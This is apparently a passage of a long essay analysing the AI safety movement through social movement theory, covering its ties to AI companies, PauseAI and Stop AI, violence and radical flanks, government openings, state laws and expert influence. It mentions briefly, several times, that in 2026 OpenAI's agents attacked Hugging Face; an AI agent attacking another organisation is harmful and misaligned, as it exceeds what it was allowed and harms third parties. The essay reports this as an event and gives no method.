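AI safety had all four. The Future of Life Institute was the bridge, because its conferences brought company researchers together with people from Oxford and MIRI. But these factors better explain why the field could build a coalition than why it chose the partner it did. Donors could have paid for conferences with AI ethicists just as easily, and public interest in AI after ChatGPT created an opening for any alliance.

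Social ties and a shared culture linked AI safety more closely to the companies than to AI ethics. Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor, and Amodei had led safety work at OpenAI before he started Anthropic. Rationalist culture was prominent in Silicon Valley, and many company leaders had absorbed its ideas there. AI ethics drew on critical theory and the social study of technology, whose practitioners were likely to see a company's power itself as the problem. A safety researcher could argue with a DeepMind founder about when superintelligence would arrive, but an ethicist might not think the question was worth asking.

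Shared identity only partly explains why people concerned about AI safety joined AI companies, because self-interest also gave them reasons to. The companies had the models, the computers and the highest salaries, and anyone who wanted to influence the most advanced systems had to deal with them. Shared identity added trust. Someone who already knew the people running a company, and knew they had read the same essays, could more easily believe that joining them would make AI safer than an outsider with the same information about computers and salaries.

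The coalition produced the field's biggest publicity success, the 2023 extinction statement, which got so much coverage largely because company heads signed it. The coalition's drawbacks are harder to measure. Campos and Schiff suggest that friendships and financial ties may discourage the field's main organisations from funding anything too hostile to the industry, which would also fit with how little money reached protest groups.

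Campos and Schiff contrast this with Henry Spira, an American animal welfare campaigner who got concessions from companies such as Revlon with very little money. He talked regularly to their employees but also threatened their reputations with advertisements and demonstrations. For most of the AI safety movement's history, its members talked a great deal with people at AI companies but hardly ever threatened the companies' reputations.

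Newer groups have tried to change who counts as part of the movement. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in AI safety still sort companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", when all of them are in the same race. ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its published plan to criticising Open Philanthropy. Both groups accept the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and they use it to argue that some no longer belong on their side.

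### PauseAI, Stop AI and violence

Joep Meindertsma's PauseAI, founded in 2023, took its central demand from the pause letter. The group forbids illegal action, and in 2024 that rule led to a split. According to PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law while protesting. The two groups largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether it was acceptable for protesters to break the law.

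Stop AI soon turned on the rest of the field. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed onto the stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, the chair of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, a murderer. In April a Stop AI protester shouted at an event with Bengio. The group has even criticised Yudkowsky, who wants AI development halted as much as anyone does. One of its best-known supporters was Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism. Stop AI drew its boundary more by hostility to the AI safety establishment than by agreement about extinction.

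In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone linked to Stop AI. The group said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who stopped him from getting money to buy weapons. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded, though in 2024 it had organised a protest with the accused member. Earlier in 2025 the Center for AI Safety had hired the podcaster John Sherman to engage the public, but quickly parted with him when it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the proper reaction to the risks.

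All three organisations were doing boundary-work, and each had something to lose if people associated it with violence. The Center for AI Safety needs officials to listen to it, PauseAI needs volunteers who trust it to be peaceful, and even Stop AI, which defends breaking the law, needed to show that blocking a door is different from hurting people. Their disavowals were very likely sincere as well, even though their reputations depended on making them.

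### Radical flanks

A movement's radicals can help or harm its moderates, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. Radicals may help by drawing attention to an issue or by making the moderates look reasonable, so that officials prefer to negotiate with them. They do harm when the public blames the whole movement for its worst members.

Experiments have found some evidence that radical groups can help moderate ones. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two studies with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group alongside either a radical group or a second moderate one. The description of the first group was the same in every version, but participants supported it more when the other group was radical. Radical methods, such as destroying property, had this effect, whereas extreme demands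 alone did not. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more.

Real protests are messier, but Social Change Lab found something similar in Britain. Insulate Britain, a climate group, blocked major roads in 2021 and was very unpopular. The Lab credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, and more moderate groups then made progress on the issue. Cathy Rogers of the Lab also told Transformer that violence can make a whole movement feel tarnished.

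There is very little evidence of either effect in AI safety. Stop AI is small, and most people have probably never heard of it. ControlAI won the support of British politicians without demonstrating, but so much else changed between 2023 and 2026 that nobody can say whether other groups' protests made politicians more receptive to its staff. Company heads did not need a radical flank to start calling for a slower pace in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company. The experiments also suggest that Yudkowsky's demands, however extreme they sound, would not by themselves make Anthropic's look moderate, because the contrast came from radical methods rather than radical demands.

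Harm is just as poorly documented. The best evidence would come from asking people about moderate AI safety groups before and after a violent act, such as the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home. It would be unwise to apply the experimental result here, because participants read about two separate groups, whereas the public may see AI safety as a single group with the same donors and ideas.

### Should AI safety build a mass movement?

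Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees them as clearly distinct, but thinks the public is very unlikely to do so when the same funders support both. He expects opponents to use every embarrassing protest against the field's researchers and policy experts, whose credibility is one of the field's main assets.

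He also expects a movement to drift from its original purpose. Most people who want AI regulated are worried about jobs, the environment or powerful companies, so a large movement would have to recruit them on those issues. Useful safety policy also changes with the technology. A campaign built in 2023 around stopping at the level of GPT-4 would have become unworkable within two years. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and still check whether deaths are falling, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Without such a measure, members would treat changes of policy as betrayal, and the movement would shift to the more popular causes.

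Leicht's most original objection is that organising could damage existing support. In the summer of 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a bill. He thinks opposition from the populist right was influential because it was plainly genuine. If donors had spent the previous year building a movement there, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the opposition as bought. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

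Rogers thinks many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to follow a complicated subject. She believes the climate movement was able to combine street protest, shareholder pressure and local campaigns because its members agreed on the goal of limiting warming, but she is unsure whether AI's critics could agree on a goal. De Simone says PauseAI US accepts people with any worry about AI, provided they support its solutions. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, points to the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined parliamentary work with popular support. But it took 20 years to end the trade and three more decades to end slavery, which offers little reassurance to people who expect superintelligence soon.

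Events have supported some of Leicht's argument. The mixture of complaints at the London march in February 2026, and the Australian recruits who care little about extinction, look like early signs of the drift he predicted. But his advice to stay clear of the book now looks mistaken. The book won over Representative Casar, for one, even before the Hugging Face attack. Leicht also thought the field lacked a demand ambitious enough to rally people. PauseAI's treaty is surely ambitious enough, but it is unclear whether it can rally many people.

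Sacks and The Stanford Review were already accusing think tanks, donors and former employees of manufacturing support when the marches were drawing only hundreds of people. Keeping away from protesters therefore offers less protection than Leicht supposes, at least from opponents who already object to the funding. His argument about violence is stronger, since violence would do more damage than a grant record.

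### What identity explains

Collective identity does not explain well how fast AI safety grew. Members of the mailing lists and LessWrong had a strong sense of "we" by 2010, but the field was still tiny then and grew later, with the grants and better AI. A strong identity may even have slowed recruitment by putting off academics who disliked the jargon, as Saphra's comparison with religious recruiting suggests.

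Collective identity helps explain whom the field trusted. AI safety's arguments about accountability overlapped with those of AI ethicists, and donors could have funded joint work, but the money and friendships went to people who had read the same essays. Identity can also explain behaviour that critics attribute to coordination. People with ties to the same donors described the Hugging Face attack in much the same terms. Some may have agreed beforehand on what to say, but people who have spent ten years arguing on the same forums would probably say similar things without coordinating.

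Donors and authors helped create this identity by paying for the conferences and writing the texts, so it is not a fully independent cause. But it can outlast its origins and lead people to oppose them. Elmore came from effective altruism and has grown more critical of it, and Stop AI heckled people who share its fear of extinction. Those quarrels were about what sort of people should be fighting the danger, and they can be explained without a grant or a new argument.

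## Political opportunity: when governments listen

The AI safety movement had much the same ideas, friendships and main donor in early 2025 as at the end of 2023, but governments treated it very differently, as the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes showed. Scholars of social movements explain such changes by political opportunity, the features of the political setting that make it easier or harder for outsiders to act and be heard.

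### From riots to a general theory

The American political scientist Peter Eisinger used the idea of political opportunity in 1973 to explain why some American cities had riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s and others did not. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer 2004) reports that riots were most likely in cities whose governments were partly open to residents. People in very open cities could complain by ordinary means, while closed cities discouraged or repressed protest. Tilly generalized this into a curve, with protest least common under very open and very closed governments.

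McAdam applied a broader version of this idea to the civil rights movement in 1982. The collapse of the southern cotton economy, black migration to northern cities and a fall in lynchings made organising less dangerous and black voters more valuable to politicians. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools then persuaded many people that they could win. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow argued that even groups with mild grievances and few resources may mobilise when they have an opening, while groups with deeper grievances and more resources may not if they lack one.

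Scholars disagree about what counts as an opening, but five conditions recur:

- political institutions are open to newcomers
- alliances among parties and other powerful groups are shifting
- the movement has powerful allies
- powerful people disagree with one another
- the state is unlikely to repress protest

The openness of political institutions can also affect how a movement behaves. Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, and concluded that activists worked through institutions where they were open and confronted the state where institutions were closed.

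### A concept that can explain anything

*Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* (Goodwin and Jasper, 1999) makes the most damaging criticism. If "opportunity" means anything that helps people act together, every movement had one by definition. A short list like the one above fails to explain many movements, so scholars add new items to cover them. One study of American protest against President Reagan's policy in Central America counted his preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the protesters were objecting to his policies there.

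Tarrow replied in *Regress and Progress in the Study of Contentious Politics* that his critics had drawn a caricature, but he too had warned against deciding what the opportunity was after seeing the result. The evidence from other movements is also mixed. Of the 11 studies Meyer lists that tested the theory against alternatives, five supported it, four did not and two were ambiguous. Goodwin's team found at least one of four standard conditions in only 59 of 100 books about movements, though some of the movements were purely cultural and the team often disagreed about how to classify cases.

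A partial remedy is to identify the opportunity before looking at the result, using only what an observer could have known at the time. Nobody writing in December 2026 can do this perfectly for 2023, but the rule at least prevents anyone from citing the Bletchley summit as evidence of the opportunity that led to it. It also helps to say whether the opportunity is for mobilising people or for changing policy, because, as Meyer argues, the two may depend on different conditions.

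| Place and date | What an observer could have seen | What the theory implies |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, April 2023 | A prime minister with a comfortable majority and an interest in technology; a new policy paper against creating an AI regulator | Quick access for well-connected people, but no new law |
| United States, April 2023 | A Democratic president with an AI policy already under way; a Republican House | Action by the president alone |
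| United States, January 2025 | A president who had promised to scrap his predecessor's AI order; his party in control of Congress | Loss of access in Washington |
| United States, early July 2026 | The same president and Congress; elections in November | Little change from the White House |
| United States, January 2027 | Democratic majorities in both chambers; the same president | Many hearings and bills, few strict laws |

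The table leaves out repression because it hardly varied. The police have arrested a few members of Stop AI, but most people in AI safety are in no danger from the state.

### Two governments in 2023

The British policy paper, published on 29 March 2023, left oversight of AI to existing regulators. On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most general AI models, partly to build up Britain's AI capabilities. A month later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. In June he announced the summit and put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published a long warning about the race to build superhuman AI.

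The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Hogarth's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Sunak kept to his stated position of not rushing to regulate.

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which was mainly about discrimination and privacy. The administration's executive order of 30 October 2023 was much broader. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model then known had used, and to share the results of their safety tests. Other parts dealt with bias, jobs and privacy. The government also set up an American safety institute, where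 Paul Christiano became head of AI safety the following spring. Congress passed no comparable law, so the next president could cancel the order without Congress.

### Did advocates find the opening or make it?

The American and British governments both wanted to act on AI before the field's best-known warnings appeared. Biden's AI policy predated ChatGPT. The British taskforce was funded a week before Hinton's resignation became public and five weeks before the extinction statement. Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after leaving the European Union. On this account, people who had studied the subject for years were ready when officials came looking for advice, and donors had made sure there were enough of them by paying for think tanks and fellowships.

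The opposite account also has some support. In March 2023 the British government saw no need for a new body, but by June it was inviting world leaders to a summit on the most serious dangers of AI. In between, the pause letter drew wide coverage, Hinton left Google, and the heads of three AI companies visited Downing Street. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 polls in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction and about 60% supported a six-month pause. But the 60% figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter and employs two of the paper's seven contributors. Because that poll asked about the movement's own proposal, its result partly reflects the movement's publicity.

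Warnings alone probably did not create the opening in Britain. The French government heard the same warnings and spent the autumn of 2023 trying to soften European rules for general-purpose AI models, partly to protect French start-ups. This suggests that Sunak's own aims mattered a great deal, but the comparison is imperfect because Britain also had DeepMind, the Oxford institute and far more people working in AI safety.

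Most likely, governments wanted to act on AI for their own reasons, and advocates, helped by friendly company heads, did much to make catastrophic risk the subject. Officials' emails and meeting diaries from the ten weeks between the policy paper and the summit announcement could test this. If they show that Downing Street decided on a summit before it heard from anyone in AI safety, then the advocates influenced only its agenda.

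### From "safety" to "security"

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute three days later, and the United States renamed its own in June.

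In a study of protest by Aboriginal people in Canada, Ramos (2008) asked for whom an opportunity exists. The question is useful here because "security" suited some people better than others. The British institute kept working on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but ministers said it would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American centre also concentrated on national security. Researchers who tested whether models could help make a biological weapon could therefore carry on much as before, while AI ethics lost a place it had only recently gained. Within AI safety, those who wanted binding rules lost most.

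The White House then tried to stop the states from making rules as well. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a March 2026 framework. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules would override some state laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argued each time that only Congress could override state laws.

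### Why advocates went to the states

The AI safety movement turned to the states before Trump shut it out of Washington. The first big state campaign, for California's SB 1047, took place in 2024, when Biden was still president, though Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Congress had not passed a broad AI law under either president, whereas a state legislature with a sympathetic majority can act within months. State legislators are also much easier to meet than members of Congress.

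Trump's return to office made the states more important. In July 2025 the Senate voted against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which showed that many Republicans disagreed with the White House. Two months later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law than the one he had vetoed. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law that December.

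An industry trade group counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These figures cover AI bills of every kind, so they don't show how much the states did about catastrophic risk. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the same trade group had asked him to veto.

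The federal government could still influence the states. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who had once worked at Google, proposed a law much like California's. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then won the Republican primary for a sitting senator's seat with 69.5% of the vote. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. Colorado's governor is a Democrat, so party loyalty does not explain every state's retreat.

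Fiefia himself does not think states are the best place to deal with catastrophic AI risks. At a panel in December 2026, he said that states were acting because Congress had not and that he planned to reintroduce his bill. But he wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states to keep control of matters such as children's safety and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

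They have also given advocates something to bargain with in Washington. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. By November Trahan was rewriting it so that state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Tarrow argued that movements can create new opportunities by acting on existing ones, and this looks like an example, although the November election results gave Trahan a reason to ask for more.

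### A voluntary accord

At the end of September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI) signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

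Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names officials and companies at the meeting, but no advocacy group or independent researcher.

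The sociologist William Gamson distinguished between a movement winning new advantages, such as a law it wanted, and winning recognition as a legitimate voice. Officials can offer recognition to avoid giving anything else. The accord does roughly the reverse, because outside audits are among the measures AI safety groups have long wanted, but the groups have no formal part in designing or checking them. Anthropic's leaders share many of the field's concerns, but they were there to speak for a company. The accord therefore gives the field very little policy access.

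The accord could become a substitute for law, depending on what Congress does next, but so far it has not eased concern in the House. In November members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members and plans to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. It would be a bad sign if companies began to cite the accord as a reason to drop those requirements, particularly if the December deadline passes and outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors were any good.

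### Talking to China without slowing down

In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. At the September meeting, Trump told reporters he was reluctant to impose new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

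The dialogue is therefore an opening for people who want governments to share information, but hardly for PauseAI. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that this could change. In their model, two states choose between racing and pausing, and a mutual pause becomes rational once both think losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the advantage of winning. If they are right, persuading officials that the danger is real could change what a government sees as its interest. However, their evidence that governments are moving this way is mostly expert statements and opinion polls, which come closer to measuring the movement's influence on scientists and the public than on governments.

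### What the theory missed in July 2026

In early July 2026, none of the conditions on the short list suggested that the White House would change its mind. Trump was still president, his party still held Congress, and his officials had spent months fighting state laws. Within three months he had signed an accord on AI safety and agreed to an alert channel with China. The obvious difference was the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from company heads that followed.

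Political opportunity theory explains this case poorly, and the claim that progress in AI drives the field's growth explains it better. The company heads' warnings may have split the elite and given the movement powerful allies, but they followed the attack and were largely a response to it. Politicians also had an election coming, and in an NBC exit poll that November more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That may explain why members of Congress were anxious, but they had known the election date all along. Counting the attack itself as a political opportunity would stretch the theory to include the claim about progress in AI.

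### Do closed doors fill the streets?

Meyer argues that excluded groups need a political opening before they can protest, whereas well-connected, largely middle-class movements protest when they lose access. He found that American campaigners against nuclear weapons reached the most people when government policy looked belligerent and officials ignored them, and that protest was least likely when the White House welcomed them. AI safety is a well-connected movement, so its loss of access in Washington in 2025 should have led to larger American protests by early 2026.

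Protests in the United States were small while the government was closed to the movement. In March 2026 a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. They gathered outside Anthropic's office, and one demand was that company heads promise to pause if all the others did, so anger at a closed government does not seem to have been the main motive. It does not explain London's larger march in February either, because British politics was fairly open at the time and ControlAI was winning over members of Parliament.

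AI safety did turn towards the public in these years. Yudkowsky and Soares had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, but in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest a month later. MIRI had changed its strategy in 2024, however, before Trump's return. Goldstone (2004) offers a better description, in which groups usually combine protest with ordinary politics. Soares, for example, spoke at a protest in the spring and briefed members of Congress in the autumn. And for people who knew how to draft a bill, a state legislature was a more natural alternative to Washington than a march.

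### When ideas and money take effect

Political opportunity is the best available explanation of why a movement with similar ideas and the same main donor won a presidential order in 2023 and almost nothing from the White House in 2025. An election had changed the administration, while the arguments about extinction were no less convincing and Open Philanthropy was still paying for policy work. Money spent before 2023 had trained people to advise officials, and the movement's ideas shaped their advice, but neither determined when officials would ask for it. Without that money and those ideas, governments would probably still have acted on AI in 2023, with more attention to jobs, discrimination and national champions.

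The theory explains much less about recruitment and funding. The number of people working in AI safety kept growing as Washington became less receptive, because technical researchers need a salary and a computer but not government permission. The theory also explains little about what happens after officials start to listen. Kolb points out in *Protest and Opportunity* that the main theories of social movements, including this one, were designed to explain how movements arise and develop, not what they achieve. McAdam and Yang Su found that protests against the Vietnam War led Congress to vote more often on whether to continue the war, but not to vote to end it.

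Something similar could happen from January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. Republicans who favour AI safety rules could make up the difference, but it would take many of them. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, so strict new rules are more likely to come from the states, unless Trump decides he wants a federal law of his own.

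## Epistemic communities: influence through expertise

A state legislator who decides to regulate advanced AI must then work out what the law should require, and few legislators know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Political opportunity helps explain when officials look for advice, while the theory of epistemic communities, which comes from international relations, tries to explain whose advice they take.

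### What Haas proposed

The American political scientist Peter Haas gave the theory its standard form. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal's special issue, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share four things:

- principles, the values that give them a reason to act
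- causal beliefs about what produces a problem and how a policy would change it
- notions of validity, their own criteria for judging whether a claim is sound
- a policy aim, a set of problems to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will benefit

In this theory, a government turns to experts when it faces a problem whose consequences it cannot estimate, often after a crisis has disrupted its usual practices. The experts interpret the problem through their shared beliefs, and their interpretation may change what the government thinks its own interests are. Some of them then take posts in ministries and international bodies, so their influence outlasts the crisis. Haas recognised that politicians may also seek expert advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have somebody to blame if it fails.

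In Haas's scheme, members of an epistemic community share both values and causal beliefs. Interest groups and social movements share only values, while members of a profession share only causal beliefs. Haas also expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if evidence contradicted their beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

In his account, these experts supply a consensus that may be mistaken, so calling AI safety an epistemic community does not settle whether AI is dangerous. He also observed that when experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the issue.

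### How a theory became a missile treaty

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles that could shoot down other missiles. A group of American physicists, economists and strategists reasoned that such defences would, counterintuitively, make a country less safe. A government with good defences might believe it could strike first and survive the retaliation. Its rival, fearing this, would build more missiles to get through the defences, and in a crisis either side might be tempted to fire early.

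*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how this argument shaped a treaty. Some of the group worked at RAND, then mainly a contractor to the US Air Force, and others advised the president. One adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had been staff director of a government study of how to protect Americans in a nuclear war, which convinced him that no defence could. The American government based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on the group's ideas, though Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with defending their own cities. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites.

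Adler claims that the experts supplied not only the technical detail but also the belief that limiting defences was in both countries' interests. This is hard to prove, because both governments also had reason to avoid paying for expensive systems that might not work. The experts also needed a government willing to back them over rival strategists, who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. Adler describes the experts as several factions that disagreed on some things but had enough common ground to stand together against their rivals.

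People in effective altruism have noticed the parallel. A forum post, also titled *The emergence of cooperation*, recommends Adler's article and calls the scientists and strategists it describes "in many ways similar to the EA community".

### A community and a culture

Writers on AI safety tend to confuse epistemic communities with epistemic cultures. In a 1999 book, the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used "epistemic culture" to mean the arrangements through which a field produces its knowledge. She compared particle physicists, who work in huge teams and spend much of their effort understanding their own detector, with molecular biologists, who work at the bench in small labs and often respond to a failed experiment by trying variations until one works. Every field has a culture in this sense, even if its members want nothing from governments. An epistemic community must also have a policy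 aim and a claim to officials' attention.

According to a summary from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in their 2024 ethnography of AI safety that overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community". They also analyse its "epistemic culture" at four sites.

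The first site is online community-building, where forums and career advisers tell newcomers which problems matter. The second is forecasting, where members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to end badly. The third is safety research, which studies these concerns through experiments. The fourth is prize competitions, which pay people to work on the field's questions. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of the danger. The sites reinforce one another. A student might encounter the arguments in a reading group, choose a career on the advice of people she met there, and then help build language models while reading safety papers on the same forums.

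This account explains convincingly how people come to think alike, but it is weaker on influence over governments. Ahmed and colleagues point out that members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, though officials may still ignore them. Ahmed and colleagues also define an epistemic community by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge, which leaves out two of Haas's features, the causal beliefs and the policy aim. Agreement in AI safety is weakest on those two features.

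### Testing the four features

Nearly everyone in AI safety wants to prevent a catastrophe, so the field has shared principles. Yet *What Is AI Safety?* notes that even researchers in the field don't use the term for every effort to reduce harm from AI. Officials use it more loosely. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with California's SB 1047, which was mainly about mass casualties and very costly damage. A model could satisfy one and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. This helped Biden's 2023 executive order cover very different worries under one heading, but it also means that an official who supports "AI safety" may not share the field's principles.

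The field's members share a rough causal account of the danger, in which very capable systems pursue goals nobody intended or help somebody do great harm. They disagree about how likely this is, and MIRI and the field's later leaders have argued for a decade about how hard it would be to prevent. Haas's causal beliefs also include beliefs about which policies would work, and the field's members disagree more about these. Among its best-known figures, Bengio and Russell signed the 2023 pause letter, while Hinton and Yudkowsky did not, Yudkowsky because he thought it asked for far too little.

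Members of the AI safety community respect explicit assumptions, numerical probabilities and arguments that survive criticism on a forum, as well as ordinary experiments. Haas requires only that experts share their criteria for validity, not that outsiders accept them, so AI safety largely meets this requirement.

The field shares only some policy goals. Most members want companies to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and protect their systems from theft, but they have not agreed on whether companies should stop building more powerful models.

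Like the nuclear experts Adler studied, the AI safety field has factions that disagree. If the theory of epistemic communities is right, the field should have influence where its members agree and little where they don't. That is roughly what has happened. Biden's executive order, California's SB 53 and the 2026 accord all included some form of testing, reporting or auditing, but no government has adopted a pause. However, ordinary politics would produce the same pattern, because testing costs companies much less than a pause.

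### Belfield's scores, six years later

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Haydn Belfield scored AI experts on five conditions under which epistemic communities tend to persuade governments. He took the conditions from *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013), in which the political scientist Mai'a Cross condensed them from a summary of other scholars' case studies. Nobody has tested the five conditions together.

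Belfield's "AI community" was much wider than AI safety. It included ethics researchers and campaigners against autonomous weapons, who sometimes used direct tactics. In 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university working with an arms company, and KAIST soon promised not to develop autonomous weapons. The 2026 scores below cover only AI safety, so the columns are not strictly comparable over time.

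| Condition | AI community in 2020, according to Belfield | AI safety in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | Yes | Yes, and more so since the Hugging Face attack |
| Experts can reach decision-makers and anticipate what others will do | Yes | Good access in Congress, poor access in the White House |
| The issue has "policy field coherence" | Mostly, though nobody had data on the harm done by autonomous weapons | Good for testing models, poor for preventing extinction |
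| Experts act early or on technical stages of policy | Yes | Less often, since campaign committees now fight elections over AI |
| Experts have high status and are more united than their rivals | Mostly | High status, but the field disagrees about a pause and has organised opponents |

Cross uses the term "policy field coherence" for issues that have respected numerical data and concern natural rather than social systems, and for proposals that suit existing institutions. The concept explains much about which parts of AI safety have done well. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes the field's policy successes to evaluations that give quantifiable results, such as those of the British institute, and to proposals that regulators can add to existing rules. Nobody has comparable numbers for the probability of extinction, and a treaty to halt AI development would need institutions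 that don't exist.

Belfield predicted that AI would become less novel and more political, and that experts' opportunity for influence would shrink but not disappear. He was right that AI would become more political. He also allowed for sudden advances that would keep creating new problems for officials, and the Hugging Face attack created such a problem.

Cross put less weight on crises than Haas did. She thought a crisis might lead officials to consult experts without following their advice, and that experts may need to establish themselves beforehand to be heard at all. Events in 2026 support both points. Soares had been making his argument for years before lawmakers were eager to hear it, and so far they have mostly listened without acting on it.

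Cross argues that epistemic communities are stronger when they are cohesive, and she looked for cohesion in selective training, frequent meetings, shared professional norms and a common culture. AI safety does well on all four, and MATS is an example of its selective training. But Cross expected cohesion to bring influence by helping experts speak with one voice, and members of the field disagree on the question that matters most to many of them.

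### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is probably the best official platform AI experts have had. Governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a review of the science on advanced AI and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Its advisory panel had members nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026.

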